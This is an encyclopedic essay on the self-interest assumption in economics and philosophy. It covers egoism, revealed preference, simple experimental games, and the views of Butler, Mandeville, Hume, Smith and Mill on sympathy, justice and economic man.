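# Self-interest and its moral limits in models of what agents want

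## What it means to assume that people are self-interested

Self-interest is a person's concern for her own welfare or gain. Economists often assume in their models that an agent's choices serve only its own welfare or, more narrowly, only the money and goods it receives. This is called the self-interest assumption. Moral philosophers and a good many economists have argued since the eighteenth century that sympathy, conscience and a sense of fairness limit the pursuit of self-interest. The dispute matters to anyone who has to specify what an agent is to pursue. A contract or constitution fit for selfish people may work badly among people who are not selfish, and vice versa.

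The assumption has lasted despite much contrary evidence. In *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) reviewed two decades of experiments. They found that most economists still routinely treated material self-interest as everyone's sole motive, although a substantial share of experimental subjects plainly cared about fairness or about how others fared. They thought it equally important that many other subjects behaved quite selfishly, even when helping would have cost them little.

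"People are self-interested" can mean at least three things. It can mean that people always do seek their own good, which philosophers call psychological egoism, or that they ought to, which is rational egoism. It can also mean merely that they choose consistently. This is utility maximisation, and it has much less to do with selfishness than its name suggests.

### Three claims under one name

Psychological egoism is the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) explains that, because the claim is about ultimate aims, a psychological egoist can accept that people help each other as a means to some benefit of their own. She can also accept that people are weak-willed and pursue their welfare badly. But she must deny that anyone ever helps another, or does a duty, for its own sake.

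The standard counterexample to the claim that people always act from self-interest is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the others. A defender of the claim may answer that the soldier could not have borne the guilt of holding back. That may be true in some cases, but nothing shows that it is true in all of them, and a soldier who would feel guilty presumably already wants to do what is right.

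The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues ran experiments to test whether people help others only for selfish reasons. They found that people who felt more empathy for someone in need helped more, and then tested selfish explanations for this one at a time. If helpers only wanted to end their own distress, an easy way out should have reduced their helping, but among high-empathy subjects it did not. Secrecy should have reduced it if they feared what others would think, but it didn't either. If they wanted the satisfaction of having helped, their mood should have depended on whether they had done the helping, but it depended on whether they believed that help was needed. They also kept helping when they learned that few others had volunteered, which gave them less to feel guilty about. One can quibble that subjects may not have believed that leaving the room would end their distress,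 but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the results very bad news for psychological egoism, which seems fair.

Few major philosophers have explicitly held psychological egoism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, though commentators most often attribute it to Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham. A weaker position, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism, is much easier to defend. It holds that people act unselfishly only rarely, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when friends, family or a favourite cause would benefit.

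Rational egoism is a claim about reasons, namely that I ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest. This "ought" need not be moral; ethical egoism is the version in which it is. A rational egoist could believe that most people are excessively generous, and think them foolish for it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the view its best-known defence. He wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that he did not see how anyone could prove that it should not count in settling what a person ultimately aims at.

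The main rival to rational egoism is the instrumental theory of rationality, on which I ought to do whatever best satisfies my preferences, whatever they are for. If the soldier most wants his comrades to live, his leap is rational on the instrumental theory, but on rational egoism it is irrational unless it somehow leaves him better off. Derek Parfit raised a different objection to rational egoism. Rational egoists hold that the timing of a benefit makes no difference in itself, so I should pay into a pension now even if I do not now care about my old age. Their obvious reason for ignoring timing is that only the amount of good matters. But if so, it is hard to see why it should matter who receives it.

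A utility function assigns numbers to a person's options, with higher numbers for the options she ranks higher. Such a function exists as long as she can compare any two options and her ranking never runs in a circle. For example, someone dividing ten coins with a stranger could keep ten, five or none. An egoist ranks these options in that order, an egalitarian puts the even split first, and a saint might put giving everything away first. The egoist's utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 300, 2 and 1, since only the order matters. When outcomes are uncertain, the gaps between the numbers matter too. In the standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in 1944, the agent then maximises the average utility of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

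Maximising utility means choosing the option one ranks highest. An egoist, an egalitarian and a saint can all do this, because the mathematics doesn't specify whose good the ranking serves. When Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler wrote of "bounded self-interest", in a passage reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Critiques of Law and Economics*, they said they were questioning the usual assumptions about what utility maximisation involves, not utility maximisation itself. Selfishness and rationality are separate simplifying assumptions, since either can be true of a person without the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), a survey of Thaler's work for his Nobel prize, likewise treats limits on people's reasoning separately from their concern for fairness.

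### Revealed preference

The theory of revealed preference turns the claim about consistency into a claim about selfishness. It derives people's preferences from their choices. If you take x when you could have had y, you have "revealed" a preference for x over y. The theory then defines your utility as a set of numbers that represents those preferences. Under these definitions, you can hardly fail to maximise your utility unless you contradict yourself by taking y over x the next time.

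The soldier chose the grenade over safety, so he preferred it, it had the higher utility for him, and he maximised his own utility. These steps follow from the definitions. It doesn't follow that he was serving his own interest, because that conclusion uses "utility" in its older sense of well-being. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, called this definitional egoism and objected to it, as Joseph Butler had objected to a forerunner of it in his sermons two and a half centuries before.

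If doing what one most wants counts as selfish, psychological egoism is true of everyone but useless. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades and one who shoves someone else onto it to save himself both do what they most want. Both are then equally selfish, and the word "selfish" no longer makes the distinction people use it to make. Actual psychological egoists would not want to defend their view this way either, since they mean to make an empirical claim that observation could refute.

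Only consistency is left to test, and even that is hard to test. Someone who orders fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday may be inconsistent, but she may also like variety, or her tastes may have changed. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory of rational behaviour could not be falsified, some who thought it could be but had not been, and some who thought it was patently false.

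Philosophers of economics still argue about what a preference is. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, rejected defining preferences by expected benefit to oneself before turning to the idea that they simply rank choices. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, a reply to challenges from Erik Angner, Francesco Guala and Johanna Thoma, Hausman (2024) calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable" and holds that a preference is a person's overall comparative judgement of the alternatives. Neither view implies that people are selfish, since both overall judgements and patterns of choice can reflect other people's welfare as easily as one's own.

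### Four uses of the assumption

Economists and political writers use the self-interest assumption in at least four ways: as a true description of what motivates people, as an approximation that predicts well enough, as a cautious worst case for designing rules, or as a standard of rational choice. Much of the disagreement arises because critics argue against one of these uses and claim to have refuted another.

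The assumption that people are self-interested is bold as a description, and a few clear cases of costly kindness or spite are enough to refute the claim that everyone is. It can also be used as an approximation, which only has to predict behavior. Camerer and Fehr (2004), in *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games*, can therefore consistently call self-interest a useful working assumption while reporting in the same sentence that a substantial fraction of people care about others' payoffs.

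The assumption that people are selfish can predict markets well even if it is false. In the 1950s the economist Vernon Smith found that when people in a laboratory trade identical goods, prices move quickly to the level that theory predicts for purely selfish traders. Hundreds of later experiments had the same result, and researchers took this as confirmation that people are selfish. Fehr and Schmidt argue that this conclusion was premature. In a competitive market, a fair-minded trader has no affordable way to make the outcome fairer, because if she turns down a harsh bargain, someone else takes it. She therefore behaves just as a selfish trader would, and researchers cannot distinguish the two from market data. Assuming self-interest works well in that setting, but its success there is no reason to trust it inside a firm or under a contract that leaves many terms unspecified.

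The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a classic statement of the worst-case use in *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He held that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man "a knave", with no end but private interest, and should arrange the offices of state so that even knaves serve the public. Hume did not think that most men were knaves, and he found it odd that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He offered two reasons for this. First, honour restrains a man acting alone, but inside a party he can count on his friends to applaud whatever helps the party, and he soon stops caring what anyone else thinks. Second, an assembly decides by majority, so once self-interest has won over the majority, the whole body acts as if it had no honest members.

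Proof that most people are honest therefore does little to undermine Hume's maxim, which is a precaution against those who are not. Evidence that rules made for knaves make decent people worse, or do more harm than the knavery they prevent, would undermine it. Experiments are even less able to refute self-interest as a standard of rational choice. If every subject in every laboratory gave money away, a rational egoist could reply that they had all made a mistake, and answering the egoist would take an argument about reasons, like Parfit's. Even if that argument succeeded, it would not show that anyone in fact behaves generously.

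### Payoffs, equilibrium and four games

Most of the experimental evidence comes from games, in which each player's result also depends on what the others do. The material payoff is the money or points a player receives, leaving out any concern for others. *Homo economicus* is the model agent that maximises only its own material payoff, and the only agent for which utility and payoff are the same. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own.

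In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science their colleague Albert Tucker gave it its name in 1950. The payoffs here will be the following, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
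|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, *Homo economicus* gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, it gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. If the agent believes the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it expects to earn 3*p* by cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, by defecting. Defecting therefore earns 1 + *p* more, an advantage that is always positive and grows as the other player becomes more likely to cooperate. Two such agents both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium, since in every other outcome at least one player would gain by switching to defection.

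The trap depends on the players' objective, not on their rationality. Suppose a player faces the same table but wants to maximise the sum of the two payoffs. If the other player cooperates, the total is 6 if she cooperates and 5 if she defects. If the other player defects, the total is 5 if she cooperates and 2 if she defects. She therefore cooperates in both cases, while maximising as consistently as *homo economicus* does.

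Repetition changes the selfish calculation too. Suppose that after each round the players meet again with probability *q*, and that your partner cooperates until you first defect, then defects from then on. Always cooperating earns 3/(1 − *q*) on average. Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*). A selfish player therefore does at least as well by cooperating whenever *q* is one half or more. So cooperation between people who expect to meet again is poor evidence of kindness, and experimenters who want to isolate concern for others have subjects play once, with strangers.

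In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide a sum, say 10, with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed; if she refuses, neither gets anything. A *homo economicus* in the responder's seat accepts any positive amount, because she prefers some money to none. A proposer of the same type, who knows this, offers the smallest positive amount possible and keeps the rest. There are other equilibria, such as one in which the responder's strategy is to refuse anything under 5 and the proposer offers 5. But a selfish responder who was offered 2 would not carry out that threat. Game theorists rule out such equilibria by requiring each choice to be the best one at every point that play could reach, and they call an equilibrium that meets this requirement subgame perfect.

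A generous offer in this game may still be selfish, since the proposer may only fear a refusal. A responder who turns down real money is harder to explain as self-interested. Fehr and Schmidt stress that in simple games like this, one player always has a selfish choice that is easy to see and best for her whatever happens, so if she passes it up, she most likely does so on purpose.

The dictator game removes the responder's power to refuse. One player divides the money, the other gets whatever the first leaves, and *homo economicus* would leave nothing. Fear of refusal cannot explain a gift, so a dictator who gives away half is not maximising her material payoff. Her gift does not refute psychological egoism, though, because she may have given the money to avoid feeling mean. Testing for that motive takes experiments designed like Batson's.

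In the trust game, both players start with some money, say 10 each. The trustor decides how much of hers to send, the experimenter doubles it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A selfish trustee returns nothing. A selfish trustor who expects this sends nothing, and both keep their 10. If the trustor had sent everything, the trustee would have held 30, and an even split would have left each of them with 15. The trustor may send money out of self-interest, hoping to get more back, but the trustee has no such reason to return any.

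## Self-interest and sympathy in eighteenth-century moral philosophy

### Virtue as disguised self-love

Eighteenth-century philosophers who wrote about self-interest were often answering Thomas Hobbes, who had explained the kinder passions as forms of concern for oneself. In *Human Nature* (1650), Hobbes described pity as imagining that another person's calamity may happen to us. He described charity as enjoyment of one's own power, since being able to satisfy other people's desires as well as one's own is good evidence of that power.

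Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, thought it was plainly wrong to explain charity as love of power. We are often glad when a friend receives some good that we could not have given him, and love of power cannot explain that. We also prefer helping one person over another even when helping either would show equal power. And if people only wanted to feel powerful, cruelty would satisfy them as well as charity.

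Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch doctor who settled in London, made a more elaborate and much ruder case. His poem *The Grumbling Hive* (1705) describes a rich and powerful hive whose bees are vain, greedy and dishonest. When the bees turn honest, their trade collapses and they leave to live simply in a hollow tree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*, he republished the poem in 1714 as part of *The Fable of the Bees: or, Private Vices, Publick Benefits*, with a set of remarks and an essay on the origin of moral virtue.

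Mandeville's "An Enquiry into the Origin of Moral Virtue" is a mock history of morality. In it, clever politicians want subjects who are useful and easy to govern, but they cannot reward everyone for giving up what they want, so they flatter them instead. They praise people who master their appetites for the public good as a superior class of being, and pride makes others want to belong to it. Mandeville calls the moral virtues "the Political Offspring which Flattery begot upon Pride". He compares the politicians to a nurse who goes into raptures over a small girl's clumsy curtsy until she learns to make a better one.

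Mandeville had answers to the obvious counterexamples. He argued that someone who snatches a baby from the fire deserves no credit, because she acted to spare herself the pain of watching it fall. Someone who does good in secret, he said, still enjoys contemplating her own worth, which is pride. Batson's experiments, in which people could easily leave instead of helping, count against his explanation of the rescue. The secret benefactor's pleasure is weak evidence of a selfish motive, because a person can enjoy having done something without having done it for the enjoyment.

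Mandeville's claim that vice benefits the public does not depend on this psychology. A labourer's wife, he wrote, will half starve herself and her husband to buy a second-hand gown because it is more genteel than the sturdy one she needs. Shopkeepers dress like merchants, merchants' wives copy the court, and the court invents new fashions to look different from them. This spending keeps weavers and tailors in work. Without pride, he reckoned, people would buy less than half as much, and fewer than a third of those then employed would have work.

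Many contemporaries thought Mandeville was recommending vice, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville* regards this as a misreading. He claimed that luxury could enrich a nation under a wise administration, not that vice would do so by itself. His economic argument is weaker than his satire, because money spent on hospitals or drains employs people just as money spent on finery does. Adam Smith later complained that Mandeville counted a passion as wholly vicious if it was vicious in any degree, and so found vice even in wearing a clean shirt. Such a broad definition makes it easy to show that a prosperous society depends on vice.

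### Butler on self-love and particular desires

Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), had a more general argument against the idea that all motives are self-love. It appears in the eleventh sermon and goes roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a general desire for her own happiness, which Butler calls self-love. Everyone also has particular desires for things such as food, honour, revenge or a friend's good.
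2. Self-love seeks external things only as a means to happiness, whereas a particular desire is for the thing itself.
3. Getting a thing gives us pleasure only because we already have some appetite for it. Otherwise we would enjoy eating food no more than swallowing a stone.
4. Happiness consists in satisfying these particular desires.
5. A creature with self-love and no other desire could therefore never be happy. People are sometimes happy, so not all their desires are self-love.

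Butler treats benevolence as one particular desire among others. Its object is another person's good, just as the object of ambition is honour, and satisfying either gives pleasure. Benevolence is therefore no more opposed to self-love than ambition is. His best comparison is with revenge. A man who ruins himself to destroy an enemy is not looking after his own interest, even though the desire and the satisfaction are his own. Few people think hatred is really self-interest, and Butler saw no better reason to think that love is.

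The argument does count against a simple form of egoism, because if happiness comes from getting what one wants, an agent cannot want only happiness. An agent built to maximise its own satisfaction would have nothing to do until someone specified what satisfied it, and that could include other people's welfare.

But the argument proves less than Butler needed. A warm bath or the smell of bread can please someone who had no desire for it beforehand, so pleasure does not always require a prior appetite. The philosopher Elliott Sober also pointed out that even if a person enjoys food only because she wants it, she may want it only because she wants enjoyment. Her desire for food is then real but not ultimate, so a psychological egoist can accept it.

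Butler's argument leaves room for benevolence among our desires, but only observation can show that people have it. Hunger does not aim at anyone else's good, and a man might want food, money and applause for their own sakes and care nothing for other people. As evidence of benevolence, Butler pointed to people who knowingly ruin themselves for a friend and to others who say they have found their chief satisfaction in charity.

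Butler also wanted to persuade his congregation that benevolence was good for them. He admitted that generosity and self-interest compete for what he called the materials of enjoyment, since money given away is gone, but he argued that they need not compete for enjoyment itself, because many people have more than they can use. He thought people confused enjoyment with its materials because they were used to thinking about property, where one person's share excludes everyone else's. He added that too much concern for oneself defeats its own purpose, much as over-fondness for a child does the child no good. Even if Butler was right, his argument is little help in predicting what the dictator will do in a dictator game, where the experimenter counts the materials of enjoyment rather than enjoyment itself.

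Near the end of the sermon, Butler conceded that when we sit down "in a cool hour", we cannot justify virtue or any other pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it will make us happy, or at least not unhappy. This sounds much like rational egoism, but it does not contradict his earlier argument, which concerns what moves people and not what they can justify. The concession also posed little threat to his defence of virtue, because he thought virtue and happiness could never finally conflict, and he expected God to ensure this. Someone who accepts the concession without his religious confidence may be unable to justify virtue when it conflicts with happiness.

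### Hume on how feelings spread

David Hume, who was some twenty years younger than Butler, used "sympathy" to mean the process by which feelings pass from one person to another, rather than pity or kindness. *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), bases this account on a general theory of the mind. The theory divides what we are aware of into impressions, which include sensations and feelings, and ideas, which are less forceful and vivid copies of impressions. For example, being in pain is an impression, while thinking about pain is an idea.

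Suppose a man comes home and finds his sister crying. He infers from her tears that she is grieving, so he has an idea of grief. Hume thought that each of us is always vividly aware of himself, and that some of this liveliness passes to our ideas of whatever is closely related to us. The sister resembles the man, stands near him and is his kin, so his idea of her grief becomes more vivid until it turns into an impression, which means that he feels grief himself.

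This process works better for relatives and countrymen than for strangers, since it depends on resemblance and closeness. It also spreads hatred and resentment as readily as good humour. *The Fellow-Feeling Paradox* (2015) attributes to Hume the view that sympathy reverberates through society, can lead to the psychology of the mob, and so cannot be the foundation of the moral order. Hume's sympathy can certainly spread a panic, but he also called it the chief source of moral distinctions. He argued that when we judge someone's character, we correct for sympathy's bias by taking up a general point of view that other people can share. A man may feel more affection for his own diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books, without thinking the servant more admirable.

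Hume admitted that our feelings do not readily follow these corrected judgements. Something else must therefore stop people from taking each other's property.

### Confined generosity and the origin of justice

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, complained that philosophers had exaggerated human selfishness so much that their descriptions were as far from nature as the monsters in fables. He thought that people rarely love any single person more than themselves, but that in nearly everyone the kind affections together outweigh the selfish ones. As evidence, he pointed out that the master of a household usually controls its money but spends most of it on his wife's pleasures and his children's education.

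Modern economists would express this by giving a weight λ to every other person's welfare in the agent's objective, where 0 means indifference and 1 means caring about that person as much as about oneself. Hume gave no numbers, but suppose a man gives a weight of 0.4 to his wife and to each of his three children, and 0.01 to a stranger. Each family member matters less to him than he does himself, but their weights add up to 1.6, so he will give up a pound if doing so benefits each of them by a pound. He would also take a pound from the stranger to give to his daughter, since he counts her gain as 0.4 and the stranger's loss as 0.01. An egoist who already had all he wanted would have no reason to take it. Hume concluded that such confined generosity is almost as unsuited to large societies as the narrowest selfishness.

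He thinks our untaught moral feelings do not help much because they are partial in the same way. For example, we blame a man who puts a chance acquaintance before his own family.

All this would do little harm if possessions were harder to steal or easier to come by. Nobody can take away my peace of mind, and someone who injures my body gains no use of it. But a thief can carry off my possessions and enjoy them as much as I did, and there are too few to satisfy everyone.

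According to Hume, the remedy is a convention by which I leave you in possession of your goods provided that you leave me in possession of mine. Nobody has to promise anything. Two men in a rowing boat pull together because each expects the other to, and people settle on rules of property gradually, as they did on languages and on gold and silver as money. Benevolence towards strangers is too weak to restrain the love of gain, but people restrain it themselves once they see that they will acquire more in a society with secure property than in one without, which is how the selfish player reasons in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

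Hume argued that justice comes from confined generosity and scarcity, and that removing either would make it pointless. Where there is plenty, as with air and usually water, nobody bothers about property. Close friends stop distinguishing between mine and yours. In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined everyone caring as much about everyone else's interest as about their own, which amounts to setting every λ at 1, and concluded that people would then have no use for justice. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because two people who cared equally about everyone could still disagree about who needed a field more, or could both turn up to plough it.

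Hume argued that self-interest explains why people set up the rules of justice, but not why they think it wrong to break them. He attributed this disapproval to sympathy. Injustice displeases us even when it is too distant to affect our own interest, because we share the uneasiness of the people it harms.

### Knaves in parliament and out of it

In politics, Hume preferred not to rely on anyone's sympathy, and his maxim was to write constitutions as if every man were a knave. The House of Commons was a difficult case for this maxim. The Commons alone could grant the king money, so it could have taken away the crown's powers one by one by attaching conditions to each grant. Hume had to explain why it had not done so if politicians were as grasping as the maxim supposes.

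Hume answered that the private interests of the members restrained the interest of the house as a body. The crown had many offices to give away, and members who hoped for one had a reason not to weaken it. Critics of the government called this corruption. Hume replied that some degree of it was inseparable from a mixed constitution, though he did not defend private bribery. But he did not think that offices would be enough without some members who were not knaves. The crown could protect the ancient constitution, he wrote, when "assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house".

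The *Enquiry* describes a more troublesome character, the "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule but breaks it when he can make a large gain without doing considerable damage to society. One well-hidden fraud will not destroy the institution of property or make others stop cooperating with him, so the argument from common interest gives him no reason to hold back.

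Hume admitted that it would be hard to satisfy a man who thought the sensible knave's reasoning needed an answer. He could point out that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation tend to give in to some larger temptation and expose themselves, but a knave could respond by being more careful. His main reply was that an honest person recoils from treachery and values being able to look back on her own conduct with satisfaction, and that the knave has exchanged this for "worthless toys and gewgaws". A man who has no such feelings will not think that he has lost anything. Butler could have told him that God would even things up in the end, but Hume could appeal only to the honest person's character. The sensible knave is therefore a serious problem for Hume, who can explain why nearly everyone wants rules of property and why most people feel bad about breaking them, but has not shown that keeping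 them is always in a person's interest.

### Smith's sympathy and the impartial spectator

Hume's friend Adam Smith also started from sympathy in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), but he gave imagination a larger role. Smith wrote that we cannot learn through our senses what another man feels, even if he is our brother on the rack. We can only imagine being in his situation, and we then feel a weaker version of what we suppose we would feel there.

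In Smith's account, sympathy responds more to a person's situation than to the feeling he displays. Until we know what provoked an angry stranger, we are more likely to side with the person he is shouting at than to share his anger. We can also feel things on people's behalf that they do not feel themselves. We blush for a man who is too boorish to notice his own rudeness, and we pity a madman who is laughing and singing.

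Philosophers still disagree about how to classify Smith's concept of sympathy. In *Adam Smith's concept of sympathy and its contemporary interpretations*, Nanay lists scholars who have read it as an early theory of how we simulate other minds, others who have called it the first correct account of empathy, and others who have found emotional contagion in some of Smith's examples. Contagion fits a few of these examples, such as the smiling face that cheers everyone who sees it, but not the madman, because anyone who caught his feelings would be laughing too.

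Smith held that we judge other people's feelings by comparing them with our own. I imagine myself in your place and compare how I would feel with how you seem to feel. If the two match, I consider your feeling proper, meaning suited to its cause. If you are sobbing over a broken cup, I cannot share your grief, so I disapprove of it. To judge whether an act deserves reward or punishment, I also imagine myself in the place of the person it affects and ask whether I would share her gratitude or resentment.

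People like others to share their feelings and dislike it when they don't. A sufferer therefore restrains her grief to a level that onlookers can share, and the onlookers try harder to imagine her loss. Smith traced the virtue of self-command to her effort and the virtue of humanity to theirs. Their feelings never become identical, but they come close enough for people to live together.

We learn to judge ourselves when we realise that others are judging our conduct and begin to look at it as they would. Actual onlookers are often a poor guide, because they take sides or don't know the facts. We therefore imagine an impartial spectator, who knows the facts and has no stake in the matter, and ask whether he could go along with our motives.

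Smith held that people want to deserve praise as well as to receive it. A sensible person gets little pleasure from applause for something she did not do, and can be content with a good act that nobody knows about. This was his answer to Mandeville, who thought that people who do good in secret are merely proud. Smith argued that wanting to be worthy of approval is not vanity, even if approval is pleasant. Mandeville might reply that satisfaction with one's own worth is still a pleasure, and so selfish. Butler's reasoning works well against that reply, because a person would get this pleasure only if she already cared about being worthy.

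### Why conscience and not benevolence

Smith needed a strong impartial spectator because he thought benevolence towards strangers was weak. He asked how a humane European would react to the news that an earthquake had swallowed up China. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on how uncertain life is, perhaps speculate about the effects on European trade, and then go about his business as calmly as before. But he would not sleep if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, a prospect that would disturb him more than the deaths of a hundred million people.

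Smith thought that the idea of the man sacrificing those lives to save his finger would horrify anyone. Benevolence cannot explain the horror, since Smith had just shown it to be a "feeble spark". He attributed the horror to "reason, principle, conscience", by which he meant the impartial spectator, who makes the man see that he is only one of a multitude and no better than anyone else in it.

If people would refuse to harm strangers for whom they feel almost nothing, something other than feeling for those strangers must be restraining them. That inference is sound, but Smith supplied the man's answer himself, and he chose a case in which most people would behave well. Most would refuse to kill to save a finger, yet many will not give up a modest sum to prevent a distant death. The passage is therefore more convincing about causing harm than about failing to prevent it. Smith also described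 the motive as a love of what is honourable and of the "superiority of our own characters", which resembles the pride that Mandeville saw behind virtue.

Smith's impartial spectator allows us to care more about ourselves than about strangers. In the race for wealth and honours, Smith wrote, a man "may run as hard as he can" to beat his competitors. Spectators accept this because they know that everyone puts himself first. But if he jostles or throws down a competitor, their indulgence ends, because they cannot sympathize with self-preference that injures someone else.

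Smith held justice and kindness to different standards. Justice mostly requires us not to harm others, so we can often satisfy it by doing nothing. He thought we may use force to make people just, but not to make them kind. He also thought a society of merchants could survive on useful exchange without mutual affection, but a society whose members were always ready to injure one another could not survive. Hume would have agreed that society depends on justice. He explained justice by what people gain from stable property, whereas Smith put more weight on the victim's resentment and the spectator's willingness to share it.

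### The "Adam Smith problem"

Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) appears to describe people differently. Smith wrote that we expect our dinner not from the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer or the baker but from "their regard to their own interest". Several nineteenth-century German economists thought that the two books contradicted each other. Karl Knies suggested in 1853 that Smith had changed his mind in France, where he lived from 1764 to 1766 and met the leading French philosophers and economists. Witold von Skarżyński made the same charge in 1878. August Oncken, who defended Smith's consistency, gave the dispute its usual name with his 1898 article "Das Adam Smith-Problem".

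The dates are evidence against the idea that Smith changed his mind between *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* and *The Wealth of Nations*. Students' notes of lectures he gave in Glasgow before he went to France already contain the point about the butcher and the brewer. He also kept revising *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* after *The Wealth of Nations* came out, and published a much enlarged edition in 1790, the year he died. He kept its opening claim that something in human nature interests us in the fortunes of others, however selfish we may be. In a preface to that edition, he wrote that *The Wealth of Nations* had carried out part of a plan he announced in 1759, which he probably would not have done if he thought the later book refuted the earlier one.

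Smith also claims less in the butcher passage than people often take from it. A person in a commercial society needs the help of a great many others, but a whole life is hardly long enough to make a few friends. Smith explains that we therefore get strangers to supply us by offering them something they want. It does not follow that the butcher is selfish at home, or that he would cheat his customers if he could. In the same book, Smith wants everyone left free to pursue his own interest only "as long as he does not violate the laws of justice", which is the same rule he applies to the race for wealth.

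So it is very hard to argue that Smith held one theory of human nature in 1759 and an incompatible one in 1776. It is less clear how closely the two books are connected. *The Wealth of Nations* makes little explicit use of sympathy or the impartial spectator, and readers disagree about whether Smith took them for granted or thought that markets could mostly do without them. He also worried about what a commercial society does to its members' morals, and in 1790 he added a chapter to *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that blames much of the corruption of our moral sentiments on our disposition to admire the rich and neglect the poor.

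Besley and Ghatak (2026), in *Moral Sentiments in Market Economies*, call the tension between Smith's books an artefact of how economics later developed. Economists came to treat markets as separate from government, people's values as consumers as separate from the conduct of firms, and pay as separate from satisfaction in the work. Besley and Ghatak drop these assumptions. In their models, a worker who believes in an organisation's purpose may accept lower pay and be at least as productive, so moral motives can affect wages and output through ordinary market forces. They find Smith's view closest to an ethics of virtue and deny that he valued moral sentiments for making markets efficient. Their models can show that moral motives and markets are compatible, but they cannot settle how Smith thought the two were related.

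### Is Smith's fellow-feeling a weight on another's utility?

Modern economists who claim Smith as an ancestor often have in mind an agent who cares about another person's utility. The simplest such agent maximises *u* + λ*v*, where *u* is the agent's own utility and *v* is the other person's. Economists generally use "sympathy" for caring about another's welfare and "empathy" for imagining oneself in her position, which a person can do without caring. Sugden (2002), in *Beyond sympathy and empathy*, argued that Smith's fellow-feeling is distinct from both.

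The difference shows in Smith's account of the pleasure of sharing a feeling. A man who tells a joke is mortified if nobody else laughs. Someone who has read a book too often to enjoy it can enjoy it again by reading it to a friend. People are even more anxious to share their sorrows with friends than their joys. Hume objected in a letter that if all sympathy were agreeable, a hospital would be a more entertaining place than a ball. In reply, Smith distinguished the feeling we share, which may be painful, from our awareness that we share it, which is always pleasant.

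Adam Smith thought that a friend's matching sadness was itself a relief to someone grieving. Putting a weight λ on another person's utility does not capture this. Suppose that two friends each give the other's utility a positive weight and that one of them is grieving. If she tells her friend, her friend will be sad too, which makes the outcome worse by both their standards, so she should keep quiet unless talking brings her some other relief. A modeller could add a term for how closely their feelings match. But that term would depend on the difference between their feelings and not on how well off either of them is, so adjusting λ could not have the same effect.

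Sugden's point can be taken too far, since a positive λ reasonably represents Smith's opening sentence, which says that other people's happiness is "necessary" to us even when we get nothing from it but the pleasure of seeing it. But λ is a poor way to represent what Smith wrote about justice. An agent with a λ of 0 trips a rival whenever he can gain by it. A higher λ makes him gentler but also less keen to win, and he will still trip the rival if the prize is large enough. Smith's runner wants to win as much as anyone and may not care at all how his rival does, but he will not trip his rival, because he could not expect an impartial spectator to go along with it.

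## Economic man and the first sympathy weight, 1836 to 1910

### Mill's deliberate simplification

Smith explained why a butcher who wants money will supply dinner to strangers, but he did not say that money is all the butcher wants. Sixty years later, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that economists should reason as if the butcher wanted almost nothing but money. He made the proposal in an 1836 essay on the definition of political economy, as economics was then usually called, and reprinted the essay in his *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844).

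On this definition, political economy treats man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge how best to get it. Mill included only two other motives, dislike of work and the desire to enjoy expensive things now, because they always accompany the pursuit of wealth and hold it back. A tailor's affection for her brother may or may not affect what she charges for a coat, but she always gives up leisure to sew it, and she can always spend her earnings instead of saving them. Mill's agent will therefore spend some of what he earns, and will stop work when another hour's pay is not worth the effort.

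Later writers called this agent economic man. Mill thought that no political economist "was ever so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus constituted". He compared the definition to Euclid's definition of a line as having length but no breadth. People still do geometry even though nobody has ever drawn such a line. Mill wished economists had printed their definition of man at the front of their books, as Euclid did with his line, so that readers would be less likely to forget that it was an assumption.

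He simplified because several causes usually act on people at once. Astronomers had to understand separately the pull that draws a planet inwards and its tendency to fly off in a straight line before they could combine the two to explain its orbit. In the same way, an economist should first work out what people would do if they were motivated only by wealth, and then make "proper allowance" for other motives. Suppose the theory predicts that a landlord will charge £120, the most any tenant would pay. If he is fond of the family that has farmed the land for forty years, the economist should predict a lower rent.

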